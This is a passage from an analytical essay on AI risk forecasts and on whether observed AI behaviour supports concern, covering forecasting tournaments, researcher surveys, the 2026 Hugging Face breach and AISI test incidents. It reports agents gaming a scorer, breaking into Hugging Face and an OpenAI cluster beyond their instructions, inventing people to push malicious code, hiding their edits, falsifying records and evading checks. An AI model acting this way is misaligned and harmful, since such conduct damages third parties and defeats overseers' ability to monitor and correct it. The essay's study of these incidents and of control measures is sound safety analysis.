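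The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict, runs a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional records of predicting events a few months or years ahead). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. The panel's dates for AGI assume that it arrives by then.

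| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI passes its four tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI passes the harder tests, including the model car | October 2032 |
| FRI superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| FRI experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050 |

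The dates in the table don't contradict each other. AI might assemble the model car in 2032 and still be worse than a good barrister or head teacher in 2045, and one occupation in which AI still falls short is enough to delay FRI's event. Treating 2032 and 2050 as two guesses about "AGI" is therefore misleading. FRI has said that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

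We can't infer much about disaster from the dates either, because an AI system could become dangerous well before it outperformed every professional, or could outperform them all and remain under control.

### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them with their own group, then argued in mixed teams, and finally reviewed what other teams had said. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the organisers rewarded people for giving persuasive reasons as well as for accuracy.

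FRI defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in population to below 5,000. The final medians for 2100 were:

| By 2100, because of AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts also gave higher estimates than the superforecasters for nuclear weapons and biological dangers, but the gap was widest for AI, and months of argument did little to narrow it. The experts' estimates could be too high, since people who work on a danger usually chose to because they were already worried about it. Superforecasters rely heavily on how often similar events have happened, which could make their estimates too low if there have been none.

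### What AI researchers say when asked

AI Impacts, the research group where Katja Grace works, has surveyed far more people. In its third survey, published in January 2024, half of the 2,778 AI researchers who responded put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5 per cent or more. Carlsmith's 2021 estimate was close to this but covered only the period up to 2070.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, was one of roughly 20,000 people invited to take the survey, but he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who already fear extinction. For some, respondents had to assume that somebody would eventually build a machine better than people at every task, which not every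 researcher accepts. He also doubts that most respondents analysed the risk carefully.

The objection is sound for the questions that were based on the assumption that someone builds such a machine. If a researcher thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of that happening, and a 10 per cent chance of disaster if it does, the chance of disaster by that route is 5 per cent, half of what a headline quoting the 10 per cent figure would suggest.

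The survey's results show how much wording matters. When Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked about extinction or disempowerment from AI in general, the median answer was 5 per cent. When they asked other respondents about the same outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control AI, it was 10 per cent. The second event is part of the first, so it can't be more likely, but many respondents were probably choosing between round numbers.

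The wording of the question moved the dates even further. Respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but for every *occupation* they gave the same chance by 2116. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so a 69-year gap is hard to justify. Dietterich suspects that the wording made people more alarmed, but this change of wording also made them expect powerful machines much later.

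The sample may have been unrepresentative too, since only about one in seven of those invited replied. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, didn't answer her invitation because she generally ignores emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspects that people who answer have less email or are keen to be heard, and so tend to be more junior. Grace defends the survey by saying it is worth knowing whether most researchers consider extinction a real concern. The results show that the worry isn't confined to a few eccentrics, but they are much less useful as a measurement of the danger.

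### Eight weeks of argument

FRI then tried to find out why thoughtful people disagree so much. In April and May 2023 it recruited eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven who weren't. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of them.

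The participants read, made forecasts, argued online and had a video call with an opponent every two weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, while the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics had more reading, including a series of essays by Karnofsky, and could question experts from DeepMind and elsewhere.

The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.1 per cent at the start to 0.12 per cent at the end, while the concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Six people in the concerned group lowered their estimates, but three did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4, not because of anything the sceptics had said.

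In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, the sceptics and the concerned group each summarised the other's best arguments, and the summaries closely matched what the other side had written, so misunderstanding wasn't the main reason they failed to agree. The sceptics thought that many things would have to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, that killing everybody is very hard, and that arguments with many theoretical steps are usually unreliable. The concerned group thought many things would have to go right to avoid one, and noted that the arrival of people had often been fatal to less intelligent species.

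The study defined existential catastrophe more narrowly than usual. Its definition covered extinction, or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for a million years. The definition excluded a future in which billions of people lived comfortably but had permanently lost all say over their lives. One concerned participant lowered an estimate partly because of this exclusion, after coming to think that a takeover was more likely to leave people alive.

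#### What would change their minds

The participants and organisers thought of about 250 possible cruxes, and the participants made forecasts on the best of them. For each one, they estimated how likely it was to happen by 2030 and how likely a catastrophe would be if it did. The table gives the medians for six of these cruxes. For comparison, the starting estimates were 25 and 0.1 per cent.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance it happens | Concerned: risk if it does | Sceptics: chance it happens | Sceptics: risk if it does |
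|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown "in the wild" | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Most people who have studied the alignment problem carefully accept a theoretical solution | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
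| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| The American economy grows by at least 4% a year on average | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.1% |

The first row was the best crux for bringing the two sides together. One typical pair, whom the researchers called Blake and Yael, started 22.7 percentage points apart, at 0.2 and 22.9 per cent. If an evaluator found those abilities, Yael's forecast would rise to 30.5 per cent and Blake's would barely move, so the gap would grow to about 30 points. If nobody found them, Yael's forecast would fall to 19.4 per cent and the gap would shrink to about 19 points. Their combined forecast gave a 22 per cent chance that an evaluator would find them. Weighting the two gaps by these odds gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, only one point less than at the start.

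The best question anyone could find would settle about a twentieth of the disagreement, mostly by making the concerned side slightly less worried if the event it asked about didn't happen. This is partly because of arithmetic, since someone who starts at 0.1 per cent can't consistently expect much more than a one-in-ten chance of rising to 1 per cent. The questions also had to be settled by 2030, which leaves another seventy years, to 2100, in which things could go well or badly.

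The second and fourth rows are less encouraging, because each group would change its mind if the people it already trusted changed theirs. If alignment researchers became less worried, the concerned group's estimate would drop from 25 to 6 per cent, but the median sceptic's wouldn't change. Deferring to people with good judgement can be sensible, but it means new evidence may affect the two sides very differently depending on who announces it.

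Economic growth, a common subject in public arguments about AI, was not a useful crux over this period. Participants disagreed about the chance of "transformative" growth, meaning a year before 2070 in which the world economy grows by more than 15 per cent. The concerned group's median was 43 per cent and the sceptics' 2 per cent, and the two groups' ranges didn't overlap. But of the 22 participants, ten thought such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four saw no effect. Some reasoned that AI this useful must be well controlled, others that it must be powerful enough to be dangerous.

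#### Agreement about the long run

The groups were much closer on how capable AI would become. Sceptics gave a 90 per cent chance, and the concerned group 88 per cent, that by 2100 somebody would develop AI better than people at mental work in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about what would follow. Sceptics expected that a long tail of jobs would still need people and that robotics would progress slowly, and they thought companies or governments might choose not to deploy the systems widely. The concerned group's median estimate for when AI would displace people as the main force shaping the future was 2045. The sceptics' median was 2450, and three of them said it would never happen.

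Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10.

| When one of these outcomes first happens | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

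The columns needn't add up to 100, because these are medians for separate questions. One group therefore put the overall chance of a very bad outcome within a thousand years at 40 per cent, and the other put it at 30. The groups differed mainly on timing. Even for the period before 2100, their figures differ by a factor of less than five, whereas their final estimates of existential catastrophe differ by a factor of more than 150.

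Part of this agreement comes from adding different fears together. The sceptics' largest worry before 2100 was that people would misuse AI and make life miserable, at 4 per cent, while the concerned group's was that AI would deliberately exterminate humanity, at 12 per cent. The groups were still far apart on whether AI would kill more than 60 per cent of humanity by 2100, with the sceptics at 1 per cent and the concerned group at 32 per cent. Nobody has a track record of forecasting a thousand years ahead, either.

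Still, "sceptic" is a misleading name for some of them. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought governments should respond to a 1 per cent chance of AI killing most of humanity in the same way as to a 25 per cent chance.

The study is good evidence that the two sides would not come to agree just by listening to each other. But it doesn't show what experts in general believe, because FRI chose the 22 participants for their strong disagreement. It also took place in 2023, before companies had agents that could work for hours.

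### How earlier forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and both groups had underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities the groups had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
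| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four, giving probabilities between two and four times as high as the superforecasters'. All four outcomes depended on language models improving faster than people expected, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than four. If they had been independent, together they would have favoured the experts by about 65 to 1.

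The result also doesn't hold for every subject. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts did worse. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram by 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than either of two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend.

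The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between people's short-run accuracy and their forecasts of extinction and every other long-term risk it checked. So short-run accuracy doesn't favour either the sceptical or the concerned position on extinction. The results do count against very late dates for powerful AI, because the forecasters who expected the slowest progress were the most surprised.

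More recent forecasts have also been too slow. One measure of AI progress is how hard a problem a model can solve without writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, one group of researchers made a median forecast that models would pass seven minutes on this measure by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Later that year, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, by the same group, estimated that the model was probably already at 15 to 40 minutes. However, GPT-6 Astra had nearly exhausted the tests, and the true figure could be anywhere from eight minutes to an hour.

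Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how well AI would do on tests, which produce results quickly. Effects on the wider economy take longer to appear and have mostly been smaller than enthusiasts expected. A forecaster who responds to surprising test results by making every predicted date earlier may therefore overcorrect.

### Whether the probabilities mean anything

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford who has written a book about prediction, thinks we can learn very little about the world from these figures. She compares the 30.5 per cent chance that nine forecasters gave in 2023 of AI killing most of humanity by 2200 with the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent for extinction by 2100. In the passage quoted by The Irish Times, she concludes that "predictions are all over the place because we are clueless". She also thinks such predictions do harm, because frightened people may hand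 power to those who promise safety.

Pinker is similarly unimpressed by Alexander, who has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three, without giving a date. Pinker jokes that this makes extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028. People who bet on the nomination lose money if they are wrong, and others can look up how similar bets turned out. Forecasts of extinction lack both checks, and nobody would be alive to collect if one were correct.

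Véliz is right that the figures don't measure the risk the way crash records measure the risk of driving. But disagreement alone doesn't show that all the estimates are worthless. Her two examples are estimates for different events, over periods that end a century apart, so ignorance doesn't explain all of the gap between them. She also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, and she would have no reason to think so if all the figures were equally uninformative.

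*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), suggests showing how much is unknown by giving two figures instead of one. Its example is a die with one face known to have a star, two known to be blank, and three unseen. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1 in 6, which CSET calls belief, and at most 4 in 6, which it calls plausibility. A single number such as 2 in 6 would hide how much you don't know. For AI the two figures would presumably be very far apart, since there is little firm evidence that a catastrophe will happen and little that rules it out.

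A government has to decide how to respond to the risk, even if it decides to do nothing. It may not need a precise estimate, only to know whether the risk is high enough to justify the cost of a measure. Suppose a safety rule costs $1 billion and would remove a hundredth of any risk that AI kills all 8 billion people. For a government willing to spend $5 million to save a life, the rule is worth adopting if the risk is above 0.00025 per cent. The sceptics' estimate of 0.12 per cent is hundreds of times higher, so both the sceptics and the concerned group should support the rule.

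If the measure costs $1 trillion and works equally well, the risk has to be above 0.25 per cent. The sceptics should now reject it and the concerned group should accept it, while the tournament's superforecasters, at 0.38 per cent, should only just accept it. The reliability of the numbers therefore matters much more for expensive measures than for cheap ones. (The assumption that a measure would remove a hundredth of the risk is no more reliable than the probabilities.)

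### How much urgency the dates justify

Any of these dates can justify spending spare time on AI risk, taking a paid job working on it, or establishing a research field. If the FRI panel's medians of 2047 and 2050 are right, research that takes 25 years has to start about now to finish in time.

The case for making AI a top public priority is stronger than it was when Karnofsky wrote in 2016. AI has mostly improved faster than forecasters expected, and a median forecast of 2032 for general AI, even by Metaculus's definition, falls within the careers of today's officials. But timing alone can't justify that priority, because officials also have to compare AI with other dangers and decide what spending on it would achieve.

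The evidence doesn't support the imminence claim, that the danger will *probably* arrive within a few years. The concerned group in FRI's study, chosen for its pessimism, gave a final median of 20 per cent for the whole period up to 2100. Alexander's highest figure is one in three, with no date. According to The Irish Times, a researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone by 2030 at more than 10 per cent, which is terrifying but far from probable.

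Joseph could drop the word "probably" and argue that a 10 per cent chance within a few years is enough to justify his treaty. That is easier to defend, but it depends on a figure that few forecasters share and on the treaty actually working. Marta expected strong systems to take decades. That may still be right, but she can no longer plan as if it were certain. Some of the measures she wants, such as testing and incident reporting, would be most useful if they were in place before the early dates.

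## Whether the observed behaviour of AI systems supports the concern

We can't test a forecast of extinction in time to use the result, but we can observe how AI systems behave now. If the risk is bounded, we would expect faults that developers notice, limit and repair, as they do with other software. If it is a distinct class of catastrophe, we would expect capable systems to pursue resources nobody told them to get, to deceive people when that helps, and to do both more as they improve.

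| What to look at | If AI's harms are bounded | If AI is a distinct class |
|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions | Errors, or shortcuts that training happened to reward | A search for access, credentials and allies, which help with almost any goal |
| Deception | Rare, and easy to trace to a badly designed task | More frequent and more skilful in more capable systems |
| Detection | Ordinary monitoring catches trouble early | Trouble takes longer to find as systems improve |
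| Repair | A repaired fault stays repaired | The fault comes back in another form |

A system that cheats because its training rewarded cheating could belong in either column, so a single incident will rarely settle the argument.

### Whether anything could count against the theory

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticise Yudkowsky and Soares's book, arguing that the most pessimistic theory of AI fits any evidence. The three co-founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They ask for a theory of training that makes predictions about today's models, and they can't find one in the book. They say it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof.

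Yudkowsky and Soares think training leaves AI systems with alien drives that only mostly coincide with being helpful. They argue that training would make a chatbot sound friendly whatever its real goals were. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. Such a plot is logically possible, but most people would want specific evidence before acting on the suspicion.

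Yudkowsky and Soares count models' misbehaviour as evidence for their view. Their examples include a model that resorted to blackmail, one that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and the antisemitic outbursts of Elon Musk's chatbot Grok. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this behaviour is rare and recognisably human. This is the weaker half of their case because, as one reader of their essay objected, a superintelligent human could also be a disaster, since that person's preferences would differ from everyone else's. The danger requires goals that conflict with people's, but those goals needn't be strange.

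Other readers answered that an argument about future systems can be sound without an experiment, and that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. They also complained that when researchers produce such behaviour in a laboratory, critics dismiss it as contrived. These are good reasons to take the possibility seriously, but they don't justify the near-certainty expressed in the book's title.

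The charge that no evidence could count against the theory is fair for one part of it. If a weak system acts friendly because it was trained to, and a strong one because it is waiting for its chance, then friendly behaviour can never be evidence of safety. But other parts can be tested. If each new generation of models took fewer unrequested steps than the last, even with no sign that anyone was watching, that would count heavily against the theory. Sceptics can make the same mistake. If they treat every incident short of catastrophe as one that people survived and learned from, only a catastrophe could refute their view.

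### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on ExploitGym, a set of exercises that each give an agent a piece of software with a known weakness and ask it to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden code. The instructions ruled out any other method. Some of the exercises are unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and these made up 93 per cent of the exercises that the agents later discussed with one another.

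OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them set up an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. About 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

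METR found that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face hoping to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They had taken only hours to work out how to produce the answer to any exercise, but they expected the scorer to read their records and reject answers obtained by the wrong route. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and 66 also wanted credentials or shared infrastructure more generally. An early report by Fortune (2026) described the agents as looking for the answers to their test, and OpenAI's account also puts more weight on that search than METR's does. METR and OpenAI agree that the agents were wrong about the scorer. It never checked how answers were obtained, so the agents could have submitted theirs days earlier and passed.

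The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and copied some private test material to a public page. They then returned to OpenAI's internal network and gained full control of a research cluster. OpenAI says its products and customer data were unaffected.

Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and its staff connected the two events the next day. Singal is therefore not quite right that OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconciles the two accounts by explaining that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

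OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 5 July, its security staff investigated an outage that the agents had caused, closed one of the agents' routes and rebuilt the affected service. The rebuild happened to wipe the message board, but the people in charge of the repair didn't know what the board was. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had built another board.

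After the attack, OpenAI locked the research model away and paused some of its training for two weeks. It now requires automated monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in tests or reinforcement learning. OpenAI reports that it restarted its largest training run on 28 August, two days after publishing its account of the attack.

### The British tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident that month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a hacking challenge inside a simulated network. AISI gave the models open internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

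In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

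The activity began on 25 July, but the institute's security team did not notice the unusual traffic until 28 July, when it stopped every run within an hour. AISI then told GitHub, which hosted the project, and helped it remove what the agents had left behind. The institute is introducing tighter limits on internet access and monitoring that can block an agent during a test.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, or 3 per cent. The other five models did not misbehave in any of their 44 runs. These results do not establish that deception grows with capability. Finding no misbehaviour in 44 runs is compatible with a true rate of about 7 per cent. The runs also weren't independent, because some agents found and used accounts that earlier ones had left for them, and most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by a single agent.

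In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without breaking the rules. Agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed, so the mistake doesn't fully explain their behaviour. AISI can't yet say how far the agents understood that the people they were deceiving were real. The answer matters a great deal for judging the agents' goals, but the malicious code would have done the same harm to anyone who installed it, whatever the agents understood.

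### The model that OpenAI held back

In late September, as Singal mentions, OpenAI announced that it wouldn't release its latest model because of safety concerns. The company had planned to release the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. In internal tests, it did not reliably stay within the limits OpenAI had set, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

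This is close to what sceptics hope for, since the developer found the fault itself and gave up a product launch because of it. But holding a model back is weak evidence of how badly it behaved, because companies differ in how serious a fault must be before they withhold a model. It also doesn't address the kind of danger that appeared in July, because the model behind most of that attack was never going to be released and did its damage from inside OpenAI's own research systems.

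### Two readings of the same incidents

Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI and now teaches at Stanford, wants the public to concentrate on near-term risks such as cybersecurity. In the interview *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), he calls it "complete and absolute nonsense" that AI systems will come alive, resent their exploitation and wipe out humanity. This dismisses the fear as films portray it, but the agents in July broke into another company without coming alive or resenting anyone.

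Much in the reports supports a calmer reading. Hugging Face's Adrien Carreira, who helped to write the company's account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents got in one another's way and spent days trying to get round a check that didn't exist. METR heard from a researcher that some agents had been trained to collaborate, which could explain why they obeyed strangers on a message board. OpenAI found that its training had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating, and developers can change what they reward. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security advisers IANS, emphasises gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance.

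OpenAI itself doesn't accept that this was only a security problem. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that it was a failure of alignment as much as of security. Nobody had asked the agents to attack anyone, and many of them wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time joined in anyway. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR's search of about 1,300 records turned up no more than six agents that even considered alerting a human being, and none that did. (A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a researcher because it counted as manipulation.)

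Training explains this behaviour but does not make it harmless. Barnett and colleagues say that developers do get what they train for, just as someone who grows up in a culture that condemns lending at interest will probably condemn it too. That was roughly true in July, and it was the problem, because OpenAI had rewarded high scores and got agents that would commit crimes to raise a score. People on the concerned side have always expected bad goals to arise this way, when developers reward something slightly different from what they want.

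The agents' interest in credentials and access that might be useful later also fits instrumental convergence. Their attitude to survival fits it less well, since several agreed to experiments that would probably end their own runs because the results would help the others. Proponents of instrumental convergence can answer that these agents had adopted the group's goal and were serving it rationally. The agents' written reasoning gives this answer some support, but the answer explains the behaviour after the fact, a habit that Barnett and colleagues criticise.

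How far this evidence should change someone's mind depends on how much more likely it was under one view than the other. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack like July's was twice as likely if the distinct-class view is right as if the bounded view is. Someone who gave the distinct-class view a 50 per cent chance beforehand should now give it about 67 per cent, while someone who gave it 1 per cent should now give it about 2. Both would be reasoning correctly, but the gap between them would have grown from 49 percentage points to 65.

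### The argument from warning shots

Zack Korman, a security engineer, read Bostrom at Oxford in 2016 and worried about AI catastrophe. He now runs a start-up that uses AI to monitor AI agents. He told Shapira that "bad things can happen without it being extinction", and he expects security failures to give people many chances to learn and, if necessary, stop.

Barnett and colleagues make a similar argument against Yudkowsky and Soares, who say people will get only one try, because methods tested on systems too weak to win must then work on a system strong enough to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues answer that there is a wide range between powerless and all-powerful. Microsoft, for example, falls within it, since nobody could easily shut the company down but it couldn't conquer the world. They expect AI systems to pass through this range too, which would let developers correct problems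 as they appear. They say this process has already made models far more obedient since GPT-1.

The sceptics are probably right that the period before much stronger systems arrive will be long enough to include some failures. But a warning helps only if somebody sees it, understands it and acts before a stronger system arrives. At OpenAI, somebody saw the first signs in late May, but nobody connected them until 20 July. In those eight weeks, the agents went from leaving each other notes to breaking into another company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several of the signs.

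OpenAI responded better once the damage was public. It called the attack a "warning shot", delayed valuable training runs and later held back a model, all of which supports Korman. It is less clear whether the repairs work. Singal mentions regular stories since July about other hacks, mostly by OpenAI's models, though some of those hacks may have happened before the repairs. OpenAI says it now monitors everything GPT-6 Astra does, including its written reasoning, and tests each such model's alignment before staff can use it. Yet eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI itself assesses Astra's reasoning as substantially harder to monitor than its predecessor's. If reasoning keeps getting harder to monitor as models improve, one of the main repairs will become less effective.

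The agents in July were also fairly easy to catch, because they made little effort to hide from people. METR found that they often reasoned about getting past automated checks but very rarely about avoiding human notice. They did learn to falsify parts of their own records, and about 7 per cent of the records METR examined contained small tests of this. The falsification was aimed at the scorer, but it could also mislead a human investigator. A system trying to deceive its developers would produce fewer warnings, so a run of obvious failures gives little assurance that there are no hidden ones.

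Shapira asked Korman who would press the stop button, since he couldn't see anyone at the AI companies ready to press it. Korman answered that another company might raise the alarm and that, if OpenAI had lost control, the President could order a drone strike. A warning from another company is quite realistic, as Hugging Face had cut off the agents and gone public before OpenAI knew the agents were its own. A drone strike would require officials to agree on the danger quickly and know which building to hit.

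### From a contained breach to a permanent loss of control

Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show how powerful the companies' tools were, but that is hard to believe of AISI, which sells nothing and had to admit that its own monitoring was inadequate. A more serious problem is that most of what outsiders know about the agents' reasoning in July came through OpenAI. The company set the dates that METR's inquiry covered, agreed the questions with METR, and could remove confidential material from the report. METR didn't examine the later break-in to OpenAI's own network, or ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

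METR took no payment, and says that the company was forthcoming and noted anything important it removed. But METR's three investigators had only six days to review over a thousand extremely long records, so they had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. They found that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reviewing, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. METR thinks Sol may have played down the agents' deception but exaggerated how well they worked together, so its errors could make the agents' behaviour look either less or more worrying than it was.

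The test conditions were also unlike ordinary use. OpenAI and AISI had both asked for hacking and removed safeguards that customers' systems have. OpenAI reports that its agents' tendency to break into infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but this is partly hindsight because it improved that monitoring after studying the attack. Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough. If one run in a thousand went wrong without the safeguards (again an invented figure), a million runs with them would still produce ten failures. AISI also says that test conditions like these have been common practice for the most advanced models.

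The largest gap is between these incidents and a lasting loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged in February to be beyond the AI systems of the time. In July people had a clear way to regain control once they started looking for it. Many of the agents stopped on 12 July, when their runs all ended at once for reasons METR couldn't establish. Others found that Hugging Face had cancelled their access, and some of those waited for it to come back. To keep running despite efforts to stop them, the agents would also have needed to copy themselves and pay for their own operation, skills that AISI measures separately.

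The February report predates the summer's events, which show that agents can organise themselves in large numbers, over several days, for a purpose nobody gave them. The events show much less about whether agents could withstand a determined response, because nobody attempted one for most of that time. Hugging Face removed the agents on the day it cut off their access, but they continued for another six days inside OpenAI, where nobody was yet looking for them.
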